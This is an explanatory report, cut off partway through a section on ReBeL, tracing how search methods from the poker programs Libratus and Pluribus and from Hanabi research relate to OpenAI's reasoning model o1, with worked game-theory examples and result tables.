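# From poker search to reasoning models: what game-theory research contributed to OpenAI's o1

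## What poker programs and reasoning models have in common

The poker program Libratus beat professional players at the two-player game in 2017, and its successor Pluribus beat them at the six-player game in 2019. OpenAI's first "reasoning model", o1, was released in 2024. It is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The computer scientist Noam Brown worked on all three. He built both poker programs with his doctoral supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, at Carnegie Mellon University, then worked at Meta on a program for the board game Diplomacy. In 2023 he moved to OpenAI, where he became a foundational contributor to o1. Some accounts trace o1 back to poker, others to the Go programs or to earlier research on language models. These accounts are hard to check because OpenAI has not published its training method for o1 and much of the testimony comes from people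 with a stake in the story.

Comparing poker programs with reasoning models requires some terms from machine learning and some from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

### Hidden information

A game has hidden information when one player knows something relevant that another does not. In a used car sale, for example, the owner knows what condition the gearbox is in, and the buyer has to consider what the owner's decision to sell suggests about the car. In poker, the hidden information is the cards in other players' hands. In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, so game theorists call them perfect-information games.

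A chess program can choose a move from the current position without knowing how the game got there. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a toy game to show why this fails when information is hidden. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player one sees it. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents on average if it landed heads and loses her 50 cents on average if it landed tails. Or she can play on and let player two guess the side, in which case she wins a dollar if he is wrong and loses a dollar if he is right. Player two's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time, which holds player one to an average of zero. If the sale values are swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time instead, although the guessing part of the game hasn't changed. His best strategy therefore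 depends on what player one could have earned by selling, even though he only guesses when she hasn't sold.

### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains the other loses, as in a ten-pound bet. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum. A wage negotiation is not, because both sides can lose if the talks collapse.

Two-player zero-sum games have a safe way to play, called a minimax equilibrium. It is a pair of strategies, each of which guarantees its player the best worst-case result. In these games it is the same as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version in which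 the winner gets two points instead of one if either player picks scissors. The equilibrium is then 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Every reply to that mix averages zero points. Rock, for example, loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two points from scissors 20% of the time.

Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. A footballer who sends every penalty to the left is highly exploitable, even if left is his better side, because a goalkeeper who has noticed can dive that way each time. Brown and Sandholm's formula for exploitability is *u*(σ\*) − *u*(σ, BR(σ)), where *u* is the player's average payoff, σ the player's strategy, σ\* the equilibrium and BR(σ) the opponent's best reply. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who keeps to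 the old habit of playing each move a third of the time loses an average of a third of a point per round, while one who always plays scissors loses two.

In a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown pointed out that an equilibrium player, who is hard to exploit, wins less money from a weak opponent than a player who targets that opponent's mistakes. The developers of poker programs still aimed for low exploitability. This suited their methods, because self-play, in which a system learns from games against copies of itself, converges on the minimax strategy in two-player zero-sum games.

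The guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players. Facebook AI (2019) illustrated this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from everyone else. Infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements are equilibria, so players who each work out a different one will end up badly spaced. Pluribus's developers therefore aimed only to beat strong humans over the long run, not to find an equilibrium.

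A mathematics problem has no opponent, and Brown warned in the same interview that applying the self-play used in two-player games to mathematics would produce "really weird behavior." So the most distinctively game-theoretic part of poker research has no obvious use in a model that answers questions.

### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It can produce whole paragraphs by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model learns to make these predictions in pre-training, when its developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that its predictions better match the words that follow.

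Reinforcement learning trains a system using a score instead of a text to imitate. The system produces an output, and training makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward can depend on whether the final answer is correct.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes on its way to an answer. Asked for 17 times 24, a person can write down 340 and 68 and add them to get 408, instead of guessing. A model that has written 340 and 68 can likewise use those numbers when it computes the next word. Every extra word requires another run of the network. This extra computation is one form of test-time compute, also called inference compute, which is computation used on a particular problem when the system is running rather than during training.

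A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, averaged 12%. These are OpenAI's own figures. The two models differ in their training as well as in how long they work on a problem, so the gap can't be attributed to test-time compute alone.

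There was a lot of room to spend more on each query. Brown wrote in his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, that the cost of training had grown rapidly, while a single query to ChatGPT without reasoning still cost less than a penny.

### A quick answer and further computation

Poker programs and reasoning models both start with a trained policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation. The policy can produce an answer immediately, but both kinds of system then use more computation on the specific hand or problem.

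In Pluribus, the policy is the blueprint, a coarse strategy for the whole game that the program computes before play. Facebook AI reported that this computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would cost less than $150 at typical cloud prices. During play, Pluribus took between one and 33 seconds at a time to work out a finer strategy for the situation it was in. In o1, the policy is the trained language model, which does its further computation in the chain of thought.

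This pattern is not unique to poker. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined networks trained on human games with look-ahead search during play. Brown compared reasoning models to AlphaGo when he explained them to Latent Space.

The similarity is also only rough. Researchers designed the second stage of a poker program by hand, as an algorithm separate from the blueprint, and gave it the rules and payoffs of the game. In o1, one network can either answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, and it learned in training how to use the extra text. Pluribus also has to account for opponents who change their strategy, while o1 has no opponent. The two differ, too, in how good the quick answer must be. Brown and Sandholm's methods can start from any blueprint strategy, however poor, but Brown told Latent Space that the reasoning approach would have gained almost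 nothing on top of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. If he is right, no insight from poker could have produced a reasoning model until language models were good enough.

### Two senses of "search"

Much of the dispute over o1's origins depends on what "search" means. In the strict sense, a search is an explicit algorithm that builds a tree of possible actions from the current situation, evaluates the ends of the branches, and works back to a choice. Chess programs, Go programs (which use Monte Carlo tree search), and Pluribus all search this way. In the loose sense, to search is to try alternatives in any way, such as looking for keys in a coat and then in the kitchen.

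o1 searches in the loose sense, since OpenAI says it learns to try another approach when the current one is not working. OpenAI also ran the model many times on the same problem and chose among the answers. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 with further training in programming generated many candidate solutions to each problem and submitted 50 of them. Choosing the 50 with test cases and a scoring function earned 213 points, against an average of 156 for a random choice. These methods do not need a search tree and were in use before o1. According to Brown's slides, the same majority vote raised the score of Minerva, an earlier language model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a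 set of mathematics problems, though the gain levelled off before 100 samples.

OpenAI's announcement describes no tree search. That leaves open whether one had some part in training the model.

Writers on the subject switch between the narrower and broader senses of "search" without saying so. Liu's notes on Brown's lecture, in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, list search as one of several techniques, alongside chains of thought and verification, which suggests the narrower sense. In an essay that Brown quotes on his last slide, the computer scientist Richard Sutton named "search and learning" as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and readers have stretched his "search" to cover almost anything done at test time. The statement that o1 brought search to language models is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that o1 inherited techniques from game-playing programs, which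 no public documentation shows, or "search" could be meant so loosely that the statement would fit almost any system that gets a second attempt.

### Timeline

- 30 January 2017: Libratus finishes a 20-day match of 120,000 hands against four professionals, ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It had computed its strategy both before and during the event.
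- 11 July 2019: Pluribus's victory at six-player poker becomes public. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives 12,400 core hours (one processor core running for one hour) for its blueprint, against about 15 million for Libratus's strategies.
- 22 November 2022: Meta AI (2022) announces Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a game of alliances and negotiation, at human level. Cicero joins a language model to planning and reinforcement learning, as Meta's Diplomacy team (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explained.
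- Mid-2023: Brown moves from Meta to OpenAI.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early version of o1.
- 2026: Reasoning models are the norm among leading systems. Brown's slides from that year have o1 working for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and current models, inside software that keeps them going, for days or weeks.

### Three claims about poker and o1

The claim that poker led to o1 can mean that OpenAI reused poker algorithms, that it applied a lesson from poker, or that reasoning models arrived sooner because of poker. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

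Whether o1 uses any procedure from Libratus or Pluribus, in training or when it runs, is a factual question that OpenAI could settle by publishing its method.

The lesson would be that computation at the moment of decision can help as much as a great deal of extra training. Researchers could have applied it to language models without using any of the mathematics of poker. Brown's slides follow this path, from planning in poker to AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, and then to the question of whether language models have a general way to scale inference compute. But he made the slides after o1 had succeeded and was describing his own career, so an earlier interview is better evidence. In February 2023, when Brown was still at Meta, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) presented "the power of spending compute at inference time" as a theme of the conversation. He was therefore making the argument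 in public before he joined OpenAI. This shows that he brought the idea with him, though his new colleagues may already have had it.

An earlier arrival for o1 is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on what other people would have done. If researchers at OpenAI had already drawn the same lesson from Go, poker research could have influenced o1 without saving any time. Brown might also have sped up o1 by being good at his job, regardless of what he had learned from poker. His own recollection also complicates the matter. He told Latent Space that he had expected the reasoning approach to take a long time to work out, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested it might not be so hard.

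The word "counterfactual" has two unrelated meanings in this report. In counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the algorithm behind modern poker programs, it refers to actions a player did not take. After a simulated hand, CFR computes how much better or worse the player would have done with each of those actions, adds each difference to that action's running total, and then favours the actions with higher totals. The counterfactual speedup of reasoning models is how much earlier they arrived than they would have without the poker research or the people who did it.

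## How Libratus and Pluribus searched during play

Libratus and Pluribus used CFR both to compute the blueprint and to refine it during a hand. CFR keeps a running total for each action, an idea that comes from a simpler rule called regret matching. Regret matching is easiest to follow in rock-paper-scissors.

### Regret matching

An action's regret in one round is what it would have earned minus what the player's strategy earned on average. Over *T* rounds these differences add up to the action's cumulative regret:

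*R*(*a*) = Σ [*u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − *u*(σₜ, *b*ₜ)], summed over rounds *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *b*ₜ is the opponent's action in round *t*, σₜ is the player's strategy (the probability of each action) and *u* is the payoff. In the next round the player chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret:

σ(*a*) = max(*R*(*a*), 0) / Σ max(*R*(*c*), 0), where the sum covers every available action *c*

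If no action has positive regret, the player picks among them with equal probability.

Suppose a player starts by choosing rock, paper, or scissors with equal probability, and the opponent throws paper. The player's mix averages zero against paper, while rock would have lost a point and scissors would have won one. Only scissors now has positive regret, so the player throws scissors in round two. If the opponent switches to rock, scissors loses a point. Rock would have done one point better, and paper two points better. The player adds these differences to the earlier regrets, and the new totals determine the mix for round three.

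| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against paper in round one | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Cumulative regret after round one | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Payoff against rock in round two | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Cumulative regret after round two | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Probability in round three | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When both players follow this rule, their strategies can keep changing in response to each other without settling. The average of each player's strategies over all the rounds does settle, and in a two-player zero-sum game it settles on an equilibrium.

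Suppose player one's average payoff per round is *v* and each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no single strategy would have earned player one more than *v* + ε per round, on average, against the strategies player two used. Any single strategy has the same average payoff against those strategies in turn as against their average, so player two's average strategy limits player one to at most *v* + ε, whatever she does. Because her gains are his losses, the same argument shows that her average strategy earns her at least *v* − ε, whatever he does. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching alone. As ε falls towards zero, these strategies approach an equilibrium.

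### From one choice to a game of poker

Both programs played Texas hold'em, which has many more decisions. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards, first three together and then two more one at a time. Players bet before any shared cards appear and again after each stage, for a total of four betting rounds. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

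Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR for games of this kind. The algorithm keeps separate regrets for every decision point, meaning everything a player can see at that moment: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. On each iteration, the amount it adds to the regret of action *a* at decision point *I* is

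π₋ᵢ(*I*) × [*v*(*I*, *a*) − *v*(*I*)]

where *v*(*I*, *a*) is the player's expected payoff from taking that action and *v*(*I*) is the expected payoff from the current strategy. The factor π₋ᵢ(*I*) is the probability that the deal and the other players' choices lead to *I*, supposing that the player does everything possible to get there. This supposition is what makes the regret "counterfactual". It allows a player who has stopped raising early in the hand to keep improving at the situations that follow a raise.

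Zinkevich and colleagues showed that reducing these separate regrets reduces regret over the whole game. Together with the argument about averages, this means a program can approach an equilibrium by playing against itself and correcting one decision at a time.

Poker programs usually run a sampled version, Monte Carlo CFR, which simulates one hand after another. Brown worked through an example in the slides for his doctoral thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. A player's last action in a simulated hand wins $50. Another action would have won $100, so the algorithm adds 50 to the regret for that other action. It then considers an alternative to an earlier choice in the hand. That alternative would have led to a situation in which the player's next action loses $500, although a different action would have won $100. The better action gains 600 in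 regret, and the earlier alternative gets −550, the difference between losing $500 and winning $50.

The total of −550 is misleading because on later passes the player will usually take the action that wins $100. A choice with a very low total may therefore turn out to be good, so the algorithm can skip it for a while but can't discard it. Skipping such choices most of the time made computing Libratus's blueprint about three times faster.

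Early mistakes also stay in the totals for a long time. Brown illustrated this with a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration picks at random and averages about −333,333, so the actions worth 0 and 1 both gain about 333,333 in regret and differ by only 1. CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, then needs 471,407 iterations before it always picks the action worth 1. Weighting each iteration by its number, so that the tenth counts ten times as much as the first, reduces this to 970. Pluribus used this weighting early in its training.

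### The blueprint and what it leaves out

Even with these savings, CFR can't cover all of no-limit hold'em. The two-player limit game, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10¹³ decision points, and researchers had essentially solved it by 2015. The two-player no-limit game has about 10¹⁶¹. Developers therefore solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, and use the solution as the blueprint for the full game.

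In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) described how they shrank the game for Libratus. They included only some bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot, since a bet of $101 hardly differs from a bet of $100. They also grouped similar hands into buckets and used the same blueprint strategy for every hand in a bucket. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush could share a bucket. An algorithm sorted the 55 million card situations in the third betting round into 2.5 million buckets, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million.

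A program that puts king-high and queen-high flushes in the same bucket loses money when the difference between them decides the hand. One remedy is a finer abstraction, which needs more memory and training. Brown recalled in his lecture slides that the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research groups played their programs against each other, "turned into a competition of scaling models."

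Libratus followed its blueprint only in the early rounds, where the abstraction was detailed enough to need no card buckets. In the last two rounds, it computed a new strategy during the hand, also without card buckets, and used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth.

### Why a program can't start from the middle of a hand

The coin game from the previous section shows why a poker program can't search from the current position alone. Player one gains 50 cents by selling the coin if it's heads and loses 50 cents if it's tails. If she plays on, she loses a dollar when player two guesses the side correctly and wins a dollar when he doesn't. His equilibrium odds of guessing heads or tails depend on how her payoff from playing on compares with what she would get by selling.

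Let *q* be the probability that he guesses heads. If the coin landed heads, playing on earns her (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* dollars on average. If it landed tails, playing on earns her *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. She compares each amount with the value of selling:

- With heads, she prefers to play if 1 − 2*q* is more than 0.50, which is true when *q* is below 1/4.
- With tails, she prefers to play if 2*q* − 1 is more than −0.50, which is true when *q* is above 1/4.

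If *q* is below 1/4, she plays on with heads and sells with tails, which earns her an average of 1/4 − *q* dollars across the two sides. If *q* is above 1/4, she sells with heads and plays on with tails, which earns her an average of *q* − 1/4. He can keep her average at zero only by setting *q* to 1/4.

These formulas agree with the payoffs in Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper: she averages 25 cents if he always guesses tails and 75 cents if he always guesses heads. A later passage in the paper mistakenly reverses the equilibrium odds and has him guess heads three quarters of the time, which would let her average 50 cents.

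In poker, the guessing stage corresponds to what researchers call a subgame, which is the rest of the hand after a particular sequence of bets and shared cards. Selling corresponds to everything the opponent could have done instead of reaching that subgame.

### Safe subgame solving

The most obvious way to search from the middle of a hand is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm tried this in the coin game with a deliberately poor blueprint, in which player one plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. If she follows it, the coin is heads with probability 3/5 when she plays on, so player two's best reply is always to guess heads.

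But she doesn't have to follow the blueprint. She can sell when the coin lands heads and play on when it lands tails, which earns her 75 cents on average. His blueprint strategy was to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeit a dollar. That would have held her to 50 cents, so the search made his strategy worse. Poker researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving.

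Safe subgame solving gives the opponent a way out. Before the guessing begins, the algorithm offers player one a choice between entering the subgame and taking a fixed payoff. The payoff equals what she could earn by playing on against the blueprint with the same coin, which is nothing with heads and 50 cents with tails. Player two looks for a guessing strategy that makes entering worth no more to her than leaving, whichever side the coin landed. If he never forfeits, this requires

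1 − 2*q* ≤ 0 with heads, and 2*q* − 1 ≤ 0.50 with tails

so *q* must lie between 1/2 and 3/4. Any such strategy holds her to 50 cents or less over the whole game, so it can't be worse than the blueprint.

The result isn't the equilibrium either, because the exit payoffs come from a poor blueprint. Libratus instead set these payoffs using estimates of what the opponent could earn against the best strategy available for the subgame. In the coin game, the correct estimates are a gain of 50 cents with heads and a loss of 50 cents with tails. With those payoffs, the two conditions become 1 − 2*q* ≤ 0.50 and 2*q* − 1 ≤ −0.50, and only *q* = 1/4 satisfies both.

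Libratus added an exit option to the subgame for every hand its opponent might hold. The algorithm dealt the opponent a random hand, let the opponent either exit for that hand's estimated value or play on, and ran CFR on this enlarged subgame.

With estimates, the new strategy is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the blueprint. But Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the correct value, the new strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only the subgames.

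The guarantee is useful only if the estimates are accurate, but even a blueprint that plays badly can produce accurate estimates. Brown and Sandholm checked this in flop hold'em, a shortened game in which betting ends after the first three shared cards. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb), a forced bet at the start of each hand. When both players play perfectly, the one in the weaker seat loses 37 mbb per hand. A blueprint from an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game lost 112 mbb per hand in that seat to a perfect opponent, yet the same abstraction estimated the loss under perfect play at 35.

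Libratus's subgame solver also accounted for what the opponent had given up to reach the subgame. For example, a two and a seven of different suits is the worst starting hand, and a sensible player folds it at once. The solver could therefore let that hand do slightly better late in the game, as long as playing it remained a mistake, and focus on hands the opponent was more likely to hold.

### Nested solving

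Opponents can also make bets that the abstraction doesn't contain. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to a nearby one, such as $101 to $100, and responded from the blueprint. Libratus instead built and solved a new subgame that included the actual bet. From the third betting round onwards, it repeated this after every bet by the opponent, fitting each new solution into the one before, which is why the method is called "nested".

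Brown and Sandholm tested nested solving in a version of flop hold'em with bets of half the pot, three quarters of the pot and the whole pot. One player's strategy left out the three-quarter bet, but the opponent could use it. When the player rounded that bet to a size in its strategy, it was exploitable for 1,465 mbb per hand. Nested solving reduced this to between 119 and 150 mbb, depending on the version of the method. A professional who discovered that a program rounds bets could exploit that weakness hand after hand.

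### Pluribus's shorter look-ahead

Libratus began its search only when the rest of the hand was small enough to solve to the end. With six players, the possibilities multiply too quickly for that. Chess programs have a similar problem, so they look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. These positions are called leaves.

Hidden information breaks this method too. Brown showed this with the version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes and the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Player one chooses first, in secret, using a program that looks only one move ahead. If the program assumes that player two will reply with the equilibrium mix, each action, and any mixture of them, is worth zero, so it might settle on 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors. Player two could then play paper every time and win an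 average of 0.6 points per round. Brown and colleagues traced the failure to the assumption that the opponent would not adapt.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), Pluribus's search lets each player choose again at the leaves, from four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The search has to find a strategy that still does well when the other players choose whichever of the four suits them best.

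The same fix works in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose player two can choose at the leaf between always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors, without seeing player one's move. The 80% rock strategy now loses to always playing paper, so the search has to return to the equilibrium mix. Four strategies can't cover everything a poker opponent might do, but they are enough to make many lopsided strategies score poorly.

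This kind of search needed very little hardware. Brown built Modicum, an earlier two-player program that used it, with a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. In *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, he described Modicum's play as master level.

Pluribus also had to avoid revealing its cards through its bets. If it bet only with its best hands, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. When it searched, it therefore computed what to do with every hand it could hold, given its betting so far, and then played the action for the hand it actually had. In the first betting round it mostly followed the blueprint, but it searched whenever an opponent's bet was far from any size in the blueprint. It searched in every later round.

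### DeepStack

Moravčík, Schmid, Burch and colleagues had already found a different way to stop the search early. In *DeepStack* (2017), they made the value of a leaf depend on how likely each player was to hold each possible hand. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the mixture of 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors has a value of −0.6, although rock alone has no fixed value. The drawback is that developers must solve huge numbers of subgames in advance to learn such values. Brown's later program ReBeL used the same kind of value. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) showed that this approach and the one with several strategies at each leaf are two cases of a single method.

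DeepStack can fairly be treated as independent work, although the two groups knew each other's research. Brown and Sandholm put an early version of their study online in 2016, and they noted that DeepStack, "following our study", used a technique similar to one form of their nested solving. But they had built on methods from five future members of the DeepStack team. Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling published the exit-payoff method in 2014, and Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and others published an improved version in 2016. Search during play would therefore probably have come to no-limit poker at about the same time without Brown and Sandholm.

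### No guarantee with six players

The argument that low regret leads to an equilibrium depends on having two players, because one player's gain is the other's loss and so the same number *v* limits what each can achieve. With six players, one player's loss may go to any of the other five, and no single number limits what all of them can achieve in this way.

In this case, CFR still ensures that each player's average result over the iterations comes to match that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. But the players' average strategies need not form an equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium in general. An equilibrium might not help much anyway, as the ring game showed, so the case for Pluribus rests on its results against people.

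### The matches

Claudico, an earlier program from Carnegie Mellon, played four professionals in 2015. According to Brown's lecture slides, it lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, and $120,000 in prize money gave the professionals a reason to try hard. Libratus won its 2017 match by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm reported a statistical significance of 99.98% for that result.

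The match results can't show how much of the swing of almost 24 big blinds came from search, because Libratus had other improvements too. It used a faster algorithm to compute its blueprint, and it had a module that added missing branches to the blueprint during the event, selecting them based on the professionals' bets.

Pluribus played in two formats. In the main trial, five professionals sat at a table with one copy of the program for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The organisers drew each day's five from a pool of 13 and divided $50,000 among the players according to their results. The players kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study the program's habits, while Pluribus used a fixed strategy that didn't adapt to them.

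After a statistical correction for some of the luck, Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm reported a one-sided *p*-value of 0.028, meaning a program that only breaks even would do this well by luck about 3% of the time. A two-sided test would double the *p*-value to 0.056, just above the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus.

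In the second format, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands and lost an average of 32 mbb per hand between them, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 and Ferguson 25, though Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant. The copies couldn't collude against the professional because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were.

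| | Libratus | Pluribus (main trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Four professionals in two-player games | Five professionals at a six-player table |
| Hands | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Average win per hand | 147 mbb | 48 mbb |
| Training | About 3 million core hours, about $100,000 | 12,400 core hours, about $144 |
| Hardware during play | 100 processors (1,200 cores) | 2 processors (28 cores) |

The win rates don't show which program was stronger, because two-player and six-player poker are different games. The training figure for Libratus, 3 million core hours, comes from Brown, while the university announced 15 million. The two counts may cover different work, since Libratus kept computing during the match. Pluribus used less than 1% as much computation in training by either count.

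### How much search was worth

No match compared either program with a copy of itself that had search switched off, but the 2017 paper compared play with and without search in three games small enough for Brown and Sandholm to compute exploitability exactly. Two were versions of flop hold'em, one with more bet sizes than the other. The third was turn hold'em, in which betting ends after the fourth shared card. For each game they built blueprints with different numbers of card buckets. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand for the smallest and largest blueprints. "New method" is the version that combined all their improvements and made the largest allowance for what the opponent had given up.

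| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | With unsafe search | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flop hold'em, few bet sizes | 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 9.6 |
| Flop hold'em, few bet sizes | 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Flop hold'em, more bet sizes | 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 49.1 |
| Flop hold'em, more bet sizes | 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 70.7 |

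The new method cut exploitability to between a tenth and a fifth of the blueprint's. Unsafe search often did about as well and once did better, but in one case it made a good blueprint almost ten times more exploitable. A developer could not have known in advance which result unsafe search would give.

Brown has said that search in poker gave the same benefit as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. His lecture slides include a chart headed "Scaling in a medium-sized poker game" and credit it to the 2017 paper. The paper reports exploitability rather than a multiple of model size, but its tables allow a rough check of his figure, using the number of buckets as a proxy for model size.

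In both versions of flop hold'em, a 200-bucket blueprint with search was almost as hard to exploit as a 30,000-bucket blueprint without it, so search helped a little less than a 150-fold increase in buckets. Search helped more in turn hold'em, where the 200-bucket blueprint with search easily beat the 20,000-bucket blueprint without it. The multiple there must be above 100. It must also be below about 276,000, because that many times more buckets would give each of the game's 55 million card situations its own bucket, and bucketing would lose no information. Brown's range fits between these limits, but the flop results fall well short of it. He may have worked from the chart rather than from these tables. His thesis slides contain another chart of a "medium-sized game", but it shows the effect of allowing more values at each leaf instead.

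Even if the range is right, it describes how finely a blueprint would have to distinguish between hands to match a coarser blueprint that uses search. It doesn't show how much training compute a given amount of test-time compute can replace, because the tables leave out the compute used by the search. And exploitability measures losses to a perfect opponent, which may differ from losses to a human professional.

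## From poker to Hanabi and Diplomacy, 2019 to 2022

Search greatly improved poker programs, but Libratus and Pluribus relied on methods made for that game. Between 2019 and 2022, Brown and his colleagues at Facebook (later Meta) tried to make search more general. They extended it to games in which players cooperate and looked for a single method that would work whether or not a game has hidden information.

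### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose as a team. They build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and a perfect score is 25. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, so teammates have to give each other hints from a limited supply. Good teams also agree on conventions. For example, a hint about a single card might mean "play this now".

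In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) treated the team's conventions as a blueprint. In the simpler version of their method, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. The searching player keeps a list of the hands it might hold. When a partner moves, it removes every hand that would have led that partner to move differently under the blueprint. On its own turn, it tests each legal action by drawing hands from the remaining list and simulating the rest of the game with everyone following the blueprint. It then takes the action with the highest average score.

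Search in poker could make a good blueprint worse. In Hanabi, Lerer and colleagues proved that it can lower the expected score by at most

2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*

where *T* is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |*A*| the number of actions and *N* the number of simulations per move. Four times as many simulations halve this limit. The guarantee is possible because the partner follows a known strategy and has no reason to exploit the searcher.

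If both players search, neither is following the blueprint any more, so they make mistakes when they rule out hands by assuming the other is. To correct this, each player repeats the other's search exactly, with the same random numbers, for every situation the other could be in. Early in a two-player game there can be nearly 10 million of these situations, so the programs delay the computation until later hints have ruled most of them out.

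The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, with the share of perfect games in brackets. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. SAD, which held the previous record, was trained by reinforcement learning.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

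With one player searching, the hand-written program outscored the best learned program playing without search. Search closed more than half of SAD's gap to a perfect score, although some deals make a perfect score impossible. Having the second player search as well raised scores by less and took much more computation. With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about two core hours with one searcher and 90 with two.

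Lerer and colleagues also trained a network to imitate SmartBot playing with search. Without search, the network scored 23.32, better than SmartBot without search. It scored 24.37 when one player also used search. Learning from search had improved the network's play without it, and starting from that stronger play made further search more effective.

The method's main limit is that the searcher must know its partner's strategy exactly, which is possible when both players are copies of the same program but not when the partner is a stranger. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) had listed play with unfamiliar partners as a separate problem, and this work did not solve it.

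### ReBeL

Libratus and Pluribus computed their blueprints without search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, searched during training as well as during play. When it played against itself, its search usually found a better move than its network would have picked alone, and training then adjusted the network towards the search result.

Poker programs couldn't copy AlphaZero directly, because its network learns a single value for each position. In poker, a position's value depends on which hands each player is likely to hold, as DeepStack's developers had recognised. DeepStack had learned such values from randomly generated situations, not from self-play.

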